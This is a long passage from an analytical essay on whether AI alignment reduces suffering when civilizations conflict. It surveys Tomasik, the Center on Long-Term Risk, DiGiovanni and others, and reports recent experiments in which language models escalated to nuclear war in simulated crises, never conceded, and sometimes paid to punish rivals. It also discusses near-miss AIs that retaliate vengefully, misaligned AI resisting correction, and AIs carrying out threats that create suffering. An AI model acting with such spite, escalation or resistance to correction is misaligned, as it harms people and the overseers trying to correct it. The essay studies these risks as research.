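Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This doesn't change the incentives, so a player who would have dared in the original game should write "dare" in the new one. Both players can therefore accept the agreement while disagreeing about who would have backed down. They must be able to make binding commitments and transfer value to each other, and they must expect both games to be played the same way.

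Such an improvement isn't always available. Without the option to concede, every outcome except a crash already gives the two players the highest possible total, 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that an outsider pay the players in advance to promise that, if both write "dare", they will give the outsider 24 in total instead of crashing. Each player would still end up with −9 in that case. If the outsider expects each player to write "dare" a sixth of the time, the promise is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a unit, which the players can share.

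For civilizations, this would replace the destruction of a war with a payment to a third party. They would need a third civilization that could receive the payment but could not influence their choices. Even then, several improvements may be possible, and the two sides could fail to agree on one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that allowing payments tends to make choosing among the improvements harder.

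*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a related method for agents that act through computer programs. If the programs' original choices would lead to a wasteful outcome, the programs "renegotiate" and replace it with one that is better for both agents.

An unaligned civilization could use these methods too, but an aligned one would benefit more if its enemies would otherwise threaten to create suffering. The methods can reduce h only if both sides understand them before making incompatible commitments.

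### What an unaligned civilization might do to others

An AI that wants only paperclips has no reason of its own to spare conscious bystanders. Tomasik argues that an arbitrary intelligence need not empathize with suffering, just as many intelligent people eat meat despite knowing that animals suffer for it. In the example at the start of this section, an unaligned civilization did only half as much damage as an aligned one because each war ruined half of the neighbour's territory. If an unaligned AI would ruin all of it, the damage is 1 whether or not the civilization is aligned.

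The AI's own forces might also suffer. Tomasik thinks robots may feel something like fear or stress if they avoid danger much as animals do. An AI could switch off those feelings for battle, but its robots might still feel distress at failing at their tasks.

Preparing for war could cause suffering even if no war came. Tomasik expects an uncontrolled AI to devote at least a few planets' worth of computing power to research, strategy and planning for a possible alien invasion. Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI might simulate the evolution of life to estimate its chance of meeting other civilizations, and that this would recreate the suffering of wild animals. It might also simulate possible wars in enough detail for the simulated victims to be conscious. If the AI ran these simulations without ever contacting another civilization, they would widen the baseline gap instead of adding to h.

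Humans might run painful simulations too. In admittedly made-up units, Tomasik assigns 80 units of suffering to an uncontrolled AI's experiments and scientific investigations and 60 to a human-inspired AI's, because human empathy might restrain the latter. By these estimates, alignment would reduce this suffering, but only by a quarter.

An unaligned civilization could also compete with better ones for influence over weaker neighbours. If it took control first, the neighbours would lose their independence and the protection a better civilization might have given them. This harm counts toward h_M even if the AI never destroys anything it values.

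### Near misses

Alignment can also partly succeed, in a near miss that leaves an AI with values close to human ones but wrong in some important respect. Sotala and Gloor warn that such a small error could lead to much more suffering than a goal completely unlike ours. An AI meant to create good lives may fill galaxies with human-like minds, while an AI indifferent to people may have little use for them.

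An essay on the website Reducing Suffering gives two examples of how alignment could go wrong. In the first, an AI has a perfect description of human values, but an error reverses the sign, so it pursues whatever humans consider worst. In the second, humans ask for as many happy minds as possible, and the AI creates slightly abnormal ones that suffer from severe mental illness. The second error seems more realistic and would cause far less suffering per mind, because the AI is not trying to cause any.

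In a conflict, a nearly aligned AI could combine the weaknesses of aligned and indifferent civilizations. It might care enough about suffering that enemies could extort it by threatening to cause some, yet misunderstand what humans would give up to prevent that suffering. It might also have learned the human desire for revenge without the restraint that usually accompanies it, and respond to a threat by making its enemy's population suffer. A fully aligned civilization would be less likely to retaliate this way, and an enemy could not use suffering to threaten a completely indifferent one.

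The risk of a near miss would be close to zero with no alignment research, because nobody would be aiming at human values, and zero with perfect alignment. The risk is highest somewhere in between, so further research could increase or reduce it depending on how advanced the field already is. Tomasik thinks the danger is greatest when AI goals roughly resemble human values but humans cannot keep control and correct the mistake.

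Suppose some research prevents two failures, each worth 0, turning one into an aligned future worth 1 and the other into a near miss. The research does net harm only if the near miss is worse than −1, so that it outweighs the aligned future. An AI that deliberately maximized suffering could be far worse than −1, so even a small chance of one could matter a great deal.

One precaution, which Sotala and Gloor attribute to Yudkowsky, is not to give an AI a complete description of human values. The AI would then not pursue the outcomes humans fear most if the sign of its objective were reversed, and an enemy trying to extort it would have less to exploit.

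The Reducing Suffering essay does not conclude that near misses are worse overall than complete failures. The AI that creates mentally ill minds might understand enough to avoid torture, while a paperclip maximizer would have no objection to simulating unbearable pain if the results were useful. Many near-miss AIs might also misunderstand consciousness and create much less of it than an aligned civilization would.

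## What follows for people who give priority to preventing suffering?

On suffering-focused views, the good lives in an aligned future count for little or nothing. The baseline gap therefore depends mainly on whether the aligned or the misaligned future contains more suffering, and it could be close to zero or negative. Suffering caused by wars and threats still counts in full, so the conflict term can determine whether alignment does good or harm.

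### How the weight on suffering changes the result

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) expresses the weight placed on suffering as an exchange rate, the amount of happiness that makes up for a given amount of suffering. As an invented example, suppose that without conflict an aligned future would contain 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, while an unaligned future would contain no happiness and 9 units of suffering. Suppose also that conflict would add 1 unit of suffering on average if Earth's civilization is aligned and 3 if it is not.

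| Happiness needed to offset one unit of suffering | Aligned future | Unaligned future | G | K | G + K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | −9 | 999 | 2 | 1,001 |
| 100 | 0 | −900 | 900 | 200 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | −9,000 | −9,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| No amount is enough (only suffering counts) | −10 | −9 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

At an exchange rate of 1, conflict adds 0.2% to the value of alignment, while at 1,000 it accounts for all of that value. For someone who counts only suffering, conflict turns alignment from slightly harmful to slightly beneficial. If the aligned civilization's conflicts added the 3 units of suffering instead, alignment would be worth −3 to this person and still 997 to a classical utilitarian.

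Someone with an exchange rate between 100 and 1,000 thinks that even the aligned future is bad, but still prefers it to the unaligned one. They could support alignment while doubting that Earth should expand into space at all. The Center compares preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for possible futures, which is worthwhile only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds one's exchange rate. In the aligned future above, that ratio is 100. Some prominent effective altruists have privately estimated it at a million to one for the future as a whole. The Center considers this far too high, partly because nobody can foresee every source of suffering.

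Anthony DiGiovanni, a co-author of the work on AI conflict and spite discussed earlier, defended very high exchange rates in 2021 with a thought experiment called the Very Repugnant Conclusion. In one world, everyone has a wonderful life and nobody suffers. In another, many people live in pure agony, and a huge number have lives barely worth living. At any finite exchange rate, enough of those barely good lives make the second world better. DiGiovanni finds it plausible that no number of them could. But if nothing can offset extreme suffering, a mediocre world without agony is better than a nearly perfect one with a tiny chance of it, which is also hard to accept.

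The exchange rate also affects what counts as damage. A classical utilitarian would see a war that painlessly wiped out a happy civilization as a catastrophe, but the war would add almost nothing to h for someone who counts only suffering. For that person, h consists of things like carried-out threats and the distress of the minds that fight.

### Tomasik's estimates for two kinds of AI

Tomasik has tried to compare, item by item, the suffering in a future with a "rogue AI", which humans don't control, and in one with a "human-inspired AI", which pursues human values. He calls the numbers made up, and the units are arbitrary.

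| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Robot workers and parts of programs that can suffer | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme projects that humans would think crazy | −10? | no entry |
| Wild animals that environmentalists insist on preserving | no entry | −0.2 |
| Environmentalists' simulations of nature | no entry | −3 |
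| Simulations that people value for their own sake | no entry | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | no entry | −15 |
| Unknown physics that would allow far more computation | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | no entry | +50 |
| Total (not Tomasik's) | −210 | −228.2 |

Human empathy could make individual programs more humane, but human values are complicated, and satisfying them may take more minds. A simulated life needs continual computation, unlike a finished paperclip. Among the entries that appear on only one side of Tomasik's comparison, the largest is for simulations that people would enjoy or value, such as violent games with conscious characters. He doesn't expect most of these simulations to contain intense suffering, but there could be very many of them. He also thinks humans are more empathetic and more sadistic than most AIs would be.

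Tomasik does not add up the entries or draw the inference that follows. By these totals, the human-inspired AI causes about 18 units more suffering than the rogue AI, a difference smaller than most of the individual entries. Neither list has an entry for war with other civilizations. If a rogue AI's wars caused 20 units more suffering than a human-inspired AI's, the ranking would reverse.

Twenty units is an average over all futures, most of which contain no such war, so each war would have to cause much more suffering than that to close the gap. With a contact probability of 0.5 and the fourfold difference in conflict-proneness from the first worked example (0.05 against 0.2), each would have to cause about 243 units, which is more than the total for either future. With the smaller difference of 0.12 against 0.15, each would have to cause about 1,200 units.

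Ordinary fighting seems unlikely to cause that much suffering, but deliberate cruelty might. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, distinguish minds that suffer as a by-product of useful work from minds designed to suffer as much as possible. They expect the designed minds to produce far more suffering from the same resources. Suppose they produce 1,000 times as much as a rogue AI's average activity would. An AI that used 1% of its resources to carry out a threat would create 2,100 units of suffering. If this happened in 1% of futures, the average across all futures would be 21 units.

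Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such threats to use few resources, because they leave everyone worse off. In this example, even an average share of 0.01% of all resources is enough to reverse the ranking, but only if alignment would prevent the threats. If alignment instead made them possible, by giving Earth's civilization a concern that enemies could exploit, the same 21 units would roughly double the existing gap.

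### Should Earth leave space to others?

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik compares space colonization from Earth with colonization by aliens. He puts the probability that human colonization would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%, before allowing for compromises between people with different values. But aliens might do worse. Humans seem more empathetic than most animals, partly because they evolved to care for their young, and people tend to agree with their own society's morals more than with a random society's.

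For the sake of argument, Tomasik supposes that colonization guided by human values would cause 0.5 units of suffering and colonization by aliens 1 unit. If Earth's civilization expands, it keeps the aliens out. If it stays at home, they come with probability P. Expansion from Earth then reduces expected suffering only if P is above 0.5.

A rogue AI, or competition that favours other values, might stop human values from guiding the expansion. Tomasik first assumes that this outcome would also cause 1 unit of suffering. If its probability, Q, is 0.5, the average suffering from Earth's expansion rises to 0.75 units, so P must be above 0.75. Tomasik thinks 0.5 is plausibly too low for Q, and a higher Q would raise the threshold further.

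He then lets rogue AIs cause a different amount of suffering, R, and assumes that aliens are as likely to create them as humans are. With Q at 0.5, the condition becomes:

P > (R + 0.5) / (R + 1)

The threshold is 0.5 if rogue AIs cause no suffering, 0.75 if they cause 1 unit, and 0.875 if they cause 3. Tomasik thought it was hard to be more than 75% confident that aliens would come, though he knew of an argument for a high probability. On the figures given earlier, other expanding civilizations are almost certain to be present under self-indication, but only about 15% likely to be under self-sampling. Whether the condition holds therefore depends largely on which rule is used.

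Tomasik mentions conflict only in passing here. To include it, let W be the average suffering from conflict between Earth's civilization and the aliens, if they exist. This extension is not Tomasik's. With R at 1, expansion from Earth now causes 0.75 + P·W units of suffering, compared with P if Earth stays at home. The condition becomes:

P > 0.75 / (1 − W)

If W is 0.1, expansion from Earth reduces suffering only if P is above 0.83. If W is 0.25 or more, expansion cannot reduce suffering even if aliens are certain to come. W includes only the additional suffering, so it is smaller if the aliens would otherwise have fought someone else over the same region.

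DiGiovanni states a more general condition for people who think human colonization of space would be bad. Let p be the probability that nonhumans colonize space if humans die out, and let x be how many times worse their colonization would be than ours. Preventing human extinction reduces harm only if x > 1/p. Tomasik's first threshold is the special case in which x is 2. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that p is 30%, so x would have to be above 3.3.

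The requirement is somewhat stricter than this, because civilizations that start later reach less space. If p also reflects the share of Earth's resources that others would use, the two earlier estimates of that share, 64% and 84%, imply that x must be above about 1.6 or 1.2. Conflict makes the requirement stricter still. If w is the average suffering from conflict when others exist, as a multiple of the suffering that human colonization causes by itself, the condition is x > 1/p + w. With p at 30% and w at 1, x must be above 4.3.

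These conditions concern whether Earth's civilization expands, which Riché's model also separates from whether it is aligned. Tomasik expects almost any capable AI to colonize space, so a failure of alignment would not usually leave space to aliens. In his calculation, alignment lowers Q, and each percentage point of reduction prevents 0.005 units of suffering, whatever the value of P. Alignment can therefore do good even when expansion does harm.

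That result depends on assuming that human values would halve the suffering, but in Tomasik's item-by-item estimates, human values slightly increase it. He presents neither set of numbers as a firm belief. The difference between them shows how easily the baseline gap can change sign on a suffering-focused view.

### The case for preventing extinction anyway

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that even people who are pessimistic about a human future have less reason to oppose it than it first seems. They accept that, on a strongly suffering-focused view, space colonization is bad in itself if the universe would otherwise stay free of suffering, but they doubt that it would.

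Suppose human colonization would create 40 units of happiness and 60 of suffering, for a net value of −20. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect an alien civilization to produce less happiness relative to suffering, and less overall of anything humans care about. If it created 20 units of happiness and 60 of suffering, its net value would be −40. If the chance that it appears is 30%, human extinction has an expected value of −12. Preventing extinction then lowers expected value by 8 units, compared with 20 if no alien civilization would appear.

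The argument also applies to people who count only suffering, but it makes less difference to them. Both civilizations in the example create 60 units of suffering, so with a 30% chance of aliens, extinction leads to 18 units on average. Preventing extinction then adds 42 units of suffering instead of 60. The possibility of aliens therefore reduces the harm of preventing extinction by 30%, compared with 60% for someone who also counts happiness. In DiGiovanni's terms, x is 2 for someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, but only 1 for someone who ignores happiness.

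Brauner and Grosse-Holz also expect future agents to do more good than harm on purpose. Some agents will want roughly what people today would want after long reflection. Many will want things that are neutral from a human point of view; a paperclip maximizer, for example, has nothing against happy people. Very few will want exactly what humans would most want to avoid.

DiGiovanni replies that enormous suffering can occur without anyone wanting it. The values that spread most successfully will probably favour creating more life, and some of those lives will be terrible. Good outcomes may also need many conditions to hold at once, whereas intense pain is bad on its own. DiGiovanni cites the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who compares a world containing only mindless pleasure, which seems not very good, with a world containing only intense pain, which seems far worse than nothing.

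The two sides disagree most directly over "cosmic rescue", the idea that a civilization from Earth could relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a rough estimate from three guesses:

- There is a 20% chance that the universe already contains many beings or things that humans would care about after reflection.
- If it does, future agents will spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on relieving the harm those beings suffer.
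- Agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on malicious ones.

On these guesses, agents use 2.5% of the resources to create suffering and about 5% to relieve it. DiGiovanni thinks 10 to 1 is the highest reasonable ratio of altruistic to malicious spending. At that ratio, the shares become about 10% for creating suffering and 4.5% for relieving it, which reverses the conclusion. The two shares are equal at a ratio of 21 to 1, and nobody has evidence precise enough to say whether the future ratio will be higher or lower than that.

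The estimate also leaves out war. Civilizations can fight over territory without malice. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves note that war harms the loser more than it helps the winner. If such fighting caused as much suffering as malicious agents could create with 2.5% of the resources, it would cancel the advantage in the original estimate.

They do not expect much fighting, because a civilization that has avoided extinction long enough to reach other stars is probably good at coordination. DiGiovanni points out that rational agents can still miss large gains from trade. The causes of war discussed earlier support this reply, because a civilization that coordinates well internally may still be unable to verify another civilization's promises.

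Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more confident about alignment. Even on the most sceptical moral view they construct, preventing extinction by misaligned AI "probably seems positive", because the AI would colonize space too. They think colonization inspired by human values would be better on nearly every moral view. DiGiovanni, citing Tomasik's discussion, very tentatively expects unaligned AI to cause slightly less suffering than humans would. If the difference is slight, a modest difference in how human and AI civilizations handle conflict could matter more.

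### Which work should come first?

If the baseline gap is small and its sign uncertain, improving alignment in general does little to prevent suffering. In the invented example at the start of this section, raising the probability of alignment by ten percentage points prevents 0.1 units of suffering. If alignment has a 50% chance of success, halving the suffering from conflict in both futures prevents 1 unit, ten times as much. A classical utilitarian would rank the two improvements the other way, because on that view the ten-point increase is worth about 100 units and halving the suffering from conflict is still worth 1. The example doesn't account for which improvement is easier to achieve.

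Some suffering-focused writers who reject other work on preventing extinction make an exception for AI alignment. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote Lukas Gloor, who considers most efforts to prevent extinction unpromising for people focused on avoiding bad outcomes, but excludes AI alignment from that judgment. Tomasik prefers research on controlling advanced AI to work on other extinction risks because a rogue AI would go on to colonize space, whereas an engineered disease could kill everyone without leading to colonization.

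The Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide is more doubtful, concluding that alignment work is unlikely to be robustly good for reducing s-risks. Alignment could prevent an AI from using suffering minds as tools or starting destructive conflicts, and could give people time to decide how to approach space. But people with ordinary values might fill space with sentient life without preventing its worst suffering, cruel rulers could use an obedient AI to cause suffering, and partly successful alignment could produce a near miss.

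Another option is to make alignment failures less harmful. Tomasik would much rather lose control of a "minimizer", such as an AI whose goal is to eliminate cancer, than of an AI whose goal is to have as much of something as possible. If physics allowed an AI to change the size of the universe, a minimizer would try to shrink it. For a minimizer, Tomasik would therefore replace the entry of −100 for unknown physics with something like +50, which would change the rogue AI's total from −210 to −60. That improvement is eight times the difference between the two original totals, but it depends on physics that may be impossible.

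A minimizer could also endanger other civilizations, since an AI whose goal is to eliminate cancer everywhere has a reason to attack any civilization whose members can get it. A design that fails safely when Earth's civilization is alone may not fail safely when there are other civilizations to meet.

The Center's 2016 essay argues more broadly for work on the worst failures, because creating a very happy future with little suffering requires a great deal of control, while avoiding the worst outcomes may require less. The beginner's guide applies this reasoning to conflict, and describes work on cooperation between AI systems as arguably more robust than alignment work, and more neglected. Such work can reduce expected losses whether or not Earth's AI is aligned, so people can support it without agreeing on whether the baseline gap is positive or negative.

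Shaping values and institutions depends less on a particular forecast. If the most powerful agents care enough about preventing extreme suffering, they will try to avoid every kind of s-risk. The guide suggests arguing carefully for suffering-focused ethics and against retribution for its own sake. It also recommends political reforms that reduce polarization and make compromise easier. Weakening the desire for revenge could directly make an aligned civilization less prone to conflict.

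Encouraging concern for more kinds of beings is riskier. A civilization that values digital minds might create many more of them, some with miserable lives. If an attempt at alignment narrowly failed, the AI could harm the beings it was meant to protect. Wider concern would also give an enemy more beings to threaten.

### What the organizations are doing

The Center on Long-Term Risk now focuses on harmful tendencies in AI systems and on failures of cooperation between them. In one research programme, it studies "personas", or bundles of related traits, in language models to understand how traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge and how to steer them. In the other, it develops the safe Pareto improvements described earlier.

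The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research overview* gives a recent example of the first programme. "Inoculation prompting" is meant to stop a model from acquiring an unwanted trait by adding a special prompt to its training examples, but similar prompts can still bring the trait out later. Riché and other researchers found that they could largely prevent this by also training the model on clearly safe examples under a variety of other prompts. The safe examples made up only 5% of the data but were repeated until they filled a quarter of the training.

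In *2025 Plans*, Taylor and Cook (2025) wrote that the Center on Long-Term Risk would build relationships with AI companies and government AI safety institutes, because many promising technical measures depend on them. The Center's plans for 2026 were to hire one to three more researchers for experimental work and to turn its ideas about safe Pareto improvements into concrete requests to AI companies (Cook, 2025, *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*). This work would matter even if Earth's civilization never met another.

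The Center also studies when such measures reliably reduce s-risks, work it calls "strategic readiness". Cook warns that many intuitive approaches can have unintended consequences, and that even the Center's own work on personas and safe Pareto improvements could make things worse.

According to the beginner's guide, the Center for Reducing Suffering's priorities include the philosophy of suffering-focused ethics, and it has analysed political changes that could encourage compromise and international cooperation. So, roughly speaking, it works on values and institutions while the other organization does technical work on AI, though both are trying to prevent the same outcomes.

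### Why cooperate with people who want a large future?

Thinking that the future will probably be bad does not justify trying to end it. DiGiovanni argues strongly against increasing the risk of extinction, because doing so would discredit efforts to reduce suffering, betray people with other values and raise the risk of catastrophes that humanity would survive. Uncertainty about ethics is another reason not to make extinction more likely.

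Tomasik also thinks that opposing expansion would mostly fail, because the people who keep developing technology will end up with most of the power and will tend to want to expand. He would rather offer them a bargain in which they expand and, in return, give more weight to preventing suffering. Suppose opposition has a 1% chance of preventing all future suffering, while a bargain has a 50% chance of reducing it by a tenth. The bargain then prevents five times as much suffering on average. Opposition would also be a mistake if expansion turns out to reduce suffering, which Tomasik considers about 30% likely.

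Opposition can be wasteful even when it has some effect. The beginner's guide imagines one group lobbying governments against space exploration while another lobbies for it. If their efforts cancel out, both would do better to spend the money on something they agree about. Groups face such choices repeatedly, and Tomasik points to computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the most successful strategies were never the first to stop cooperating but did retaliate when the other side stopped.

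A more speculative argument supports cooperating with aliens even without any contact. If distant agents reason much as we do, our decision to respect their values is evidence that they will respect ours. People who accept evidential decision theory may therefore have a reason to act on a compromise among many agents' values. The *Center on Long-Term Risk 2023 Fundraiser* (2023) points out that it then becomes much more important for AI systems, even aligned ones, to cooperate well with agents that have different values.

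The possible gains among people on Earth don't depend on that theory. In a version of the earlier invented example without conflict, alignment has a 50% chance of success. People who count only suffering agree to help with alignment, raising the chance to 55%. In exchange, the others accept safeguards that reduce the aligned future's happiness from 1,000 units to 950 and its suffering from 10 to 8. Expected suffering falls from 9.5 units to about 8.5, and the expected value for a classical utilitarian rises from about 491 to 514.

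## Can work done now affect a conflict so far away?

Contact with another civilization may be hundreds of millions or billions of years away. Any civilization that lasts that long will know far more about war, bargaining and aliens than people do today, so it can presumably work out for itself how to avoid a war. Cook acknowledges this problem, and also that people alive now may be unable to influence anything so far ahead.

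Cook answers that work done now could affect a distant conflict through lock-in. If an early AI's values, decision theory or commitments stay fixed, the people who design it could affect how it treats other civilizations, even if they know nothing about those civilizations.

### What would have to last

Cook's answer works only if someone establishes a trait early, every successor keeps it, and it makes a difference when the two civilizations meet.

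Values seem more likely to be fixed early if alignment fails. An unaligned AI with a definite goal has no reason to leave that goal open, whereas people who want to reflect on their values would not want an early AI to settle them. Commitments may be fixed early in either case, because competition on Earth could push an aligned or unaligned AI to bind itself before anyone had thought it through.

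*Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts that events fairly likely to happen within our lifetimes, such as the creation of institutions enforced by AI, will have extremely persistent effects. It disputes the common assumption that, apart from human extinction, the effects of what people do now will eventually fade. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go* describes how such an institution might work. An AI could enforce a constitution and settle disputes about its meaning by asking digital versions of the people who wrote it. Digital minds don't age, and they could be copied exactly onto new hardware whenever the old hardware wore out.

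*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) treats the feasibility of such stability separately from its probability. It lists several things that made past institutions unstable, including ageing and death, technological and social changes that favoured new values, and foreign intervention. Advanced AI could remove ageing and death as causes, and a single civilization that controlled all the space around it would face no foreign intervention. Contact with another civilization would make intervention possible again, so a trait could survive for a billion years and then disappear soon after the meeting it was supposed to influence.

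A lock-in would have to be extraordinarily stable to last 200 million years. *Until the stars burn out* gives the expected duration of a lock-in as (1/k) − 1 years, where k is the average probability that it ends in any given year. If k is one in a million, the lock-in's expected duration is about a million years, and its chance of lasting 200 million is practically zero. For an even chance of lasting that long, k would have to be about one in 290 million.

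Uncertainty about k, the yearly chance that lock-in ends, makes very long lock-in more likely than a best guess of k would suggest. Suppose there is a 90% chance that k is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is one in 10 billion. Lock-in then has almost a 10% chance of lasting 200 million years, practically all of it from the case where k is one in 10 billion. The chance of lasting that long therefore depends on how probable it is that lock-in can be almost perfectly stable, and hardly at all on its typical duration.

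Some traits would last better than others. According to the same essay, a lock-in could end if the AI was maintaining it only as a means to something else and found a better means. A bargaining tactic is a means, so a more knowledgeable successor would replace it. Spite and concern for others can be ends in themselves, and an AI has no reason to give up its ends just because it has learned more. An AI might also keep its decision theory if it uses that theory to judge the alternatives. For example, an AI that counts only the effects of its own acts may see no benefit in a theory that also counts the choices of its distant copies.

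Some traits of a civilization's first AI may no longer matter by the time it meets another civilization. Hundreds of millions of years of research might give any civilization good ways to verify promises and coordinate, whatever its first AI was like. But that research would not necessarily make a spiteful civilization want peace, so spite in the first AI could still matter. Even then, the other civilization's aims might decide the outcome.

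The table gives invented probabilities for a trait such as spite.

| Step | Chance that it holds, if the earlier steps do | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Early designers or an early AI fix the trait | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Successors keep it until contact | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| It makes a difference at contact | 0.25 | 0.015 |

None of these chances is tiny, but their product is only 1.5%. Suppose that conflict would reduce the value of the future by 0.1 on average, on a scale where an aligned future is worth 1. Suppose that a research project has a 1% chance of preventing that loss if all the steps hold. The project is worth 0.01 × 0.015 × 0.1 = 0.000015. In a future of 100,000 galaxies, that is equivalent to one and a half galaxies. If each chance in the table were half as large, the project would be worth about a fifth of a galaxy.

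The usual case for alignment relies on much the same first two steps, because an aligned AI's values also have to last if they are to shape distant galaxies. Doubts about lock-in therefore weaken the case for both alignment work and work on conflict. Only the last step is specific to conflict.

### Could AI assistants do the research later?

Even if lock-in is possible, people may not need to study conflict between civilizations yet. If they build intent-aligned AI systems, those systems could plausibly do the research much faster. The Center on Long-Term Risk partly accepts this objection in its 2022 post on intent alignment. It recommends giving low priority to questions that can wait, and working instead on how people should use these systems to prevent conflict.

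Some decisions may come before the assistants have finished. An AI might commit itself early to a response to other civilizations, perhaps even ones it has never observed, by reasoning about what they would do. The Center proposes a manual for the people who oversee AI systems. It would have to be written before those systems exist, and it might tell overseers to prevent some kinds of reasoning altogether, including reasoning about distant superintelligences.

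The assistants' judgment may also be poor. Developers train AI systems partly on human feedback, and few people have thought carefully about bargaining between superintelligent agents. If the feedback rewards bad reasoning, the assistants could learn it and use it in their research. The overseers might not notice, because they would be relying on those assistants to explain the subject. Better feedback would help only if people worked out what it should be before training.

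If an AI becomes misaligned and resists correction before AI systems can contribute much to this research, there may be no later opportunity. Suppose that alignment fails half the time, and that in 10% of the cases where it succeeds, the AI would make a disastrous commitment before its assistants' research was ready. Advice for overseers then matters in 5% of futures, while work on the motives of misaligned AI matters in 50%. If the harm at stake is the same, the two are equally valuable only if the advice is ten times as likely to work.

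Work on aligned AI could well be much likelier to succeed, since overseers can follow a manual, whereas a misaligned AI is difficult to steer in any particular direction. The Center thinks it would be easier to make a misaligned AI less eager for conflict than to make it cautious about commitments. A simple measure would be to reward helpful behaviour towards others and punish harmful behaviour early in training. This might be useful even for a system trained alone, because its training will probably still expose it to "virtual" agents that it could learn to help or harm.

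### Changing how any AI treats its rivals

Much alignment research changes only the probability that an AI is aligned. Other work changes what happens between an AI and its rivals, and some of it could help whether or not the AI is aligned. Examples include surrogate goals and training methods that avoid rewarding sabotage.

The two kinds of work depend on conflict in different ways. Let L_A be the expected loss from conflict if Earth's civilization is aligned (q·c_A·h_A in the earlier formula) and L_M the expected loss if it is unaligned. The conflict term is K = L_M − L_A, so it depends only on the difference between them. If p is the probability of alignment, work that reduces both losses by a fraction r is worth:

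r·[p·L_A + (1 − p)·L_M]

The value of reducing losses from conflict depends on the size of those losses and hardly at all on how much they differ between an aligned and a misaligned civilization. Suppose that the probability of contact is 0.5, that 15% of contacts lead to conflict whether or not Earth's civilization is aligned, and that each conflict does damage of 1. The expected loss is then 0.075 in either case, so K, the difference, is zero. If an aligned future is worth 1 more than a misaligned one before counting conflict, raising the probability of alignment by one percentage point is worth 0.01, the same as it would be without conflict. Halving the expected loss in both cases is worth 0.0375.

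If such work has only a 25% chance of still mattering at contact, as in the table above, its value falls to about 0.009, slightly less than that of the extra percentage point of alignment. (This comparison omits the first two steps, which reduce both values about equally.) Halving the losses would be hard, especially if neighbours start most of the wars. A 10% reduction would be worth about 0.002, the same as a fifth of a percentage point of alignment.

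If each conflict caused damage of 20 instead of 1, K would still be zero, and conflict would still add nothing to the value of alignment. But the 10% reduction would be worth 0.0375, nearly as much as four percentage points of alignment. People who expect aligned and unaligned civilizations to be equally prone to very destructive wars therefore have little reason to revise their view of alignment work, but a strong reason to support work on reducing conflict.

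### How current AI agents behave in conflicts

Some of this work can begin with existing systems. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, both sides announced an action and secretly chose what they would actually do. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

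No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes that Payne could follow up. Every game ended with a winner, so the models may have had less reason to compromise than two civilizations that could divide a region.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. In games without a deadline, it seldom used nuclear weapons and lost every time it faced another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it far more restrained than it was.

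Trade negotiations went much more peacefully. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2. A buyer and a seller bargained over the quantity and price of a product, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. Private information can cause wars, but these agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time. It did slow the bargaining, which took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution, and the delay lost the agents between 21% and 34% of the possible gains.

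The prompts told each agent how patient to be, and these instructions accounted for 90% of the variation in how the gains were split that Liang and Xu could attribute to their experimental design. A successor might not inherit behavior that comes from a prompt. But the split also differed by company. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer received an average of 70% of the gains with Alibaba's models and 40% with OpenAI's.

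Understanding the other side may not be enough to bargain well. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had been told what their negotiating partners wanted. The agents used this information accurately in their reasoning, but it did not reliably get them better deals. Opening offers influenced the final agreements more than the two sides' priorities did. This is a small reason to doubt that a civilization will bargain well just because it knows a lot, though a distant successor to these agents might have none of their weaknesses.

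Spite is harder to measure. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, asked eight models to choose between options that gave points to themselves and to a rival. One set of options was:

| Option | Points for the model | Points for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | −2 |
| D | −1 | −6 |

A model maximizing only its own points should choose A. Choosing D instead lowers its score by 6 points and the rival's by 13. With this set of options, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick moved towards those that punished the rival but lowered its own score, while a model from the French company Mistral stayed cooperative. In another version, one of Alibaba's Qwen models gave up four points to lower the score of a rival that had apparently played aggressively.

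These results are weak evidence of spite. The experimenters made up the rival's moves, and the prompt presented the game as a scored evaluation, so a model may have tried to finish ahead because that appeared to be the task. The scoring is also confusing. A measure labelled "self-first" rises when a model gives up its own points. In one version, the paper treats choosing option B as fairness for the Mistral model but as seeking an advantage for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

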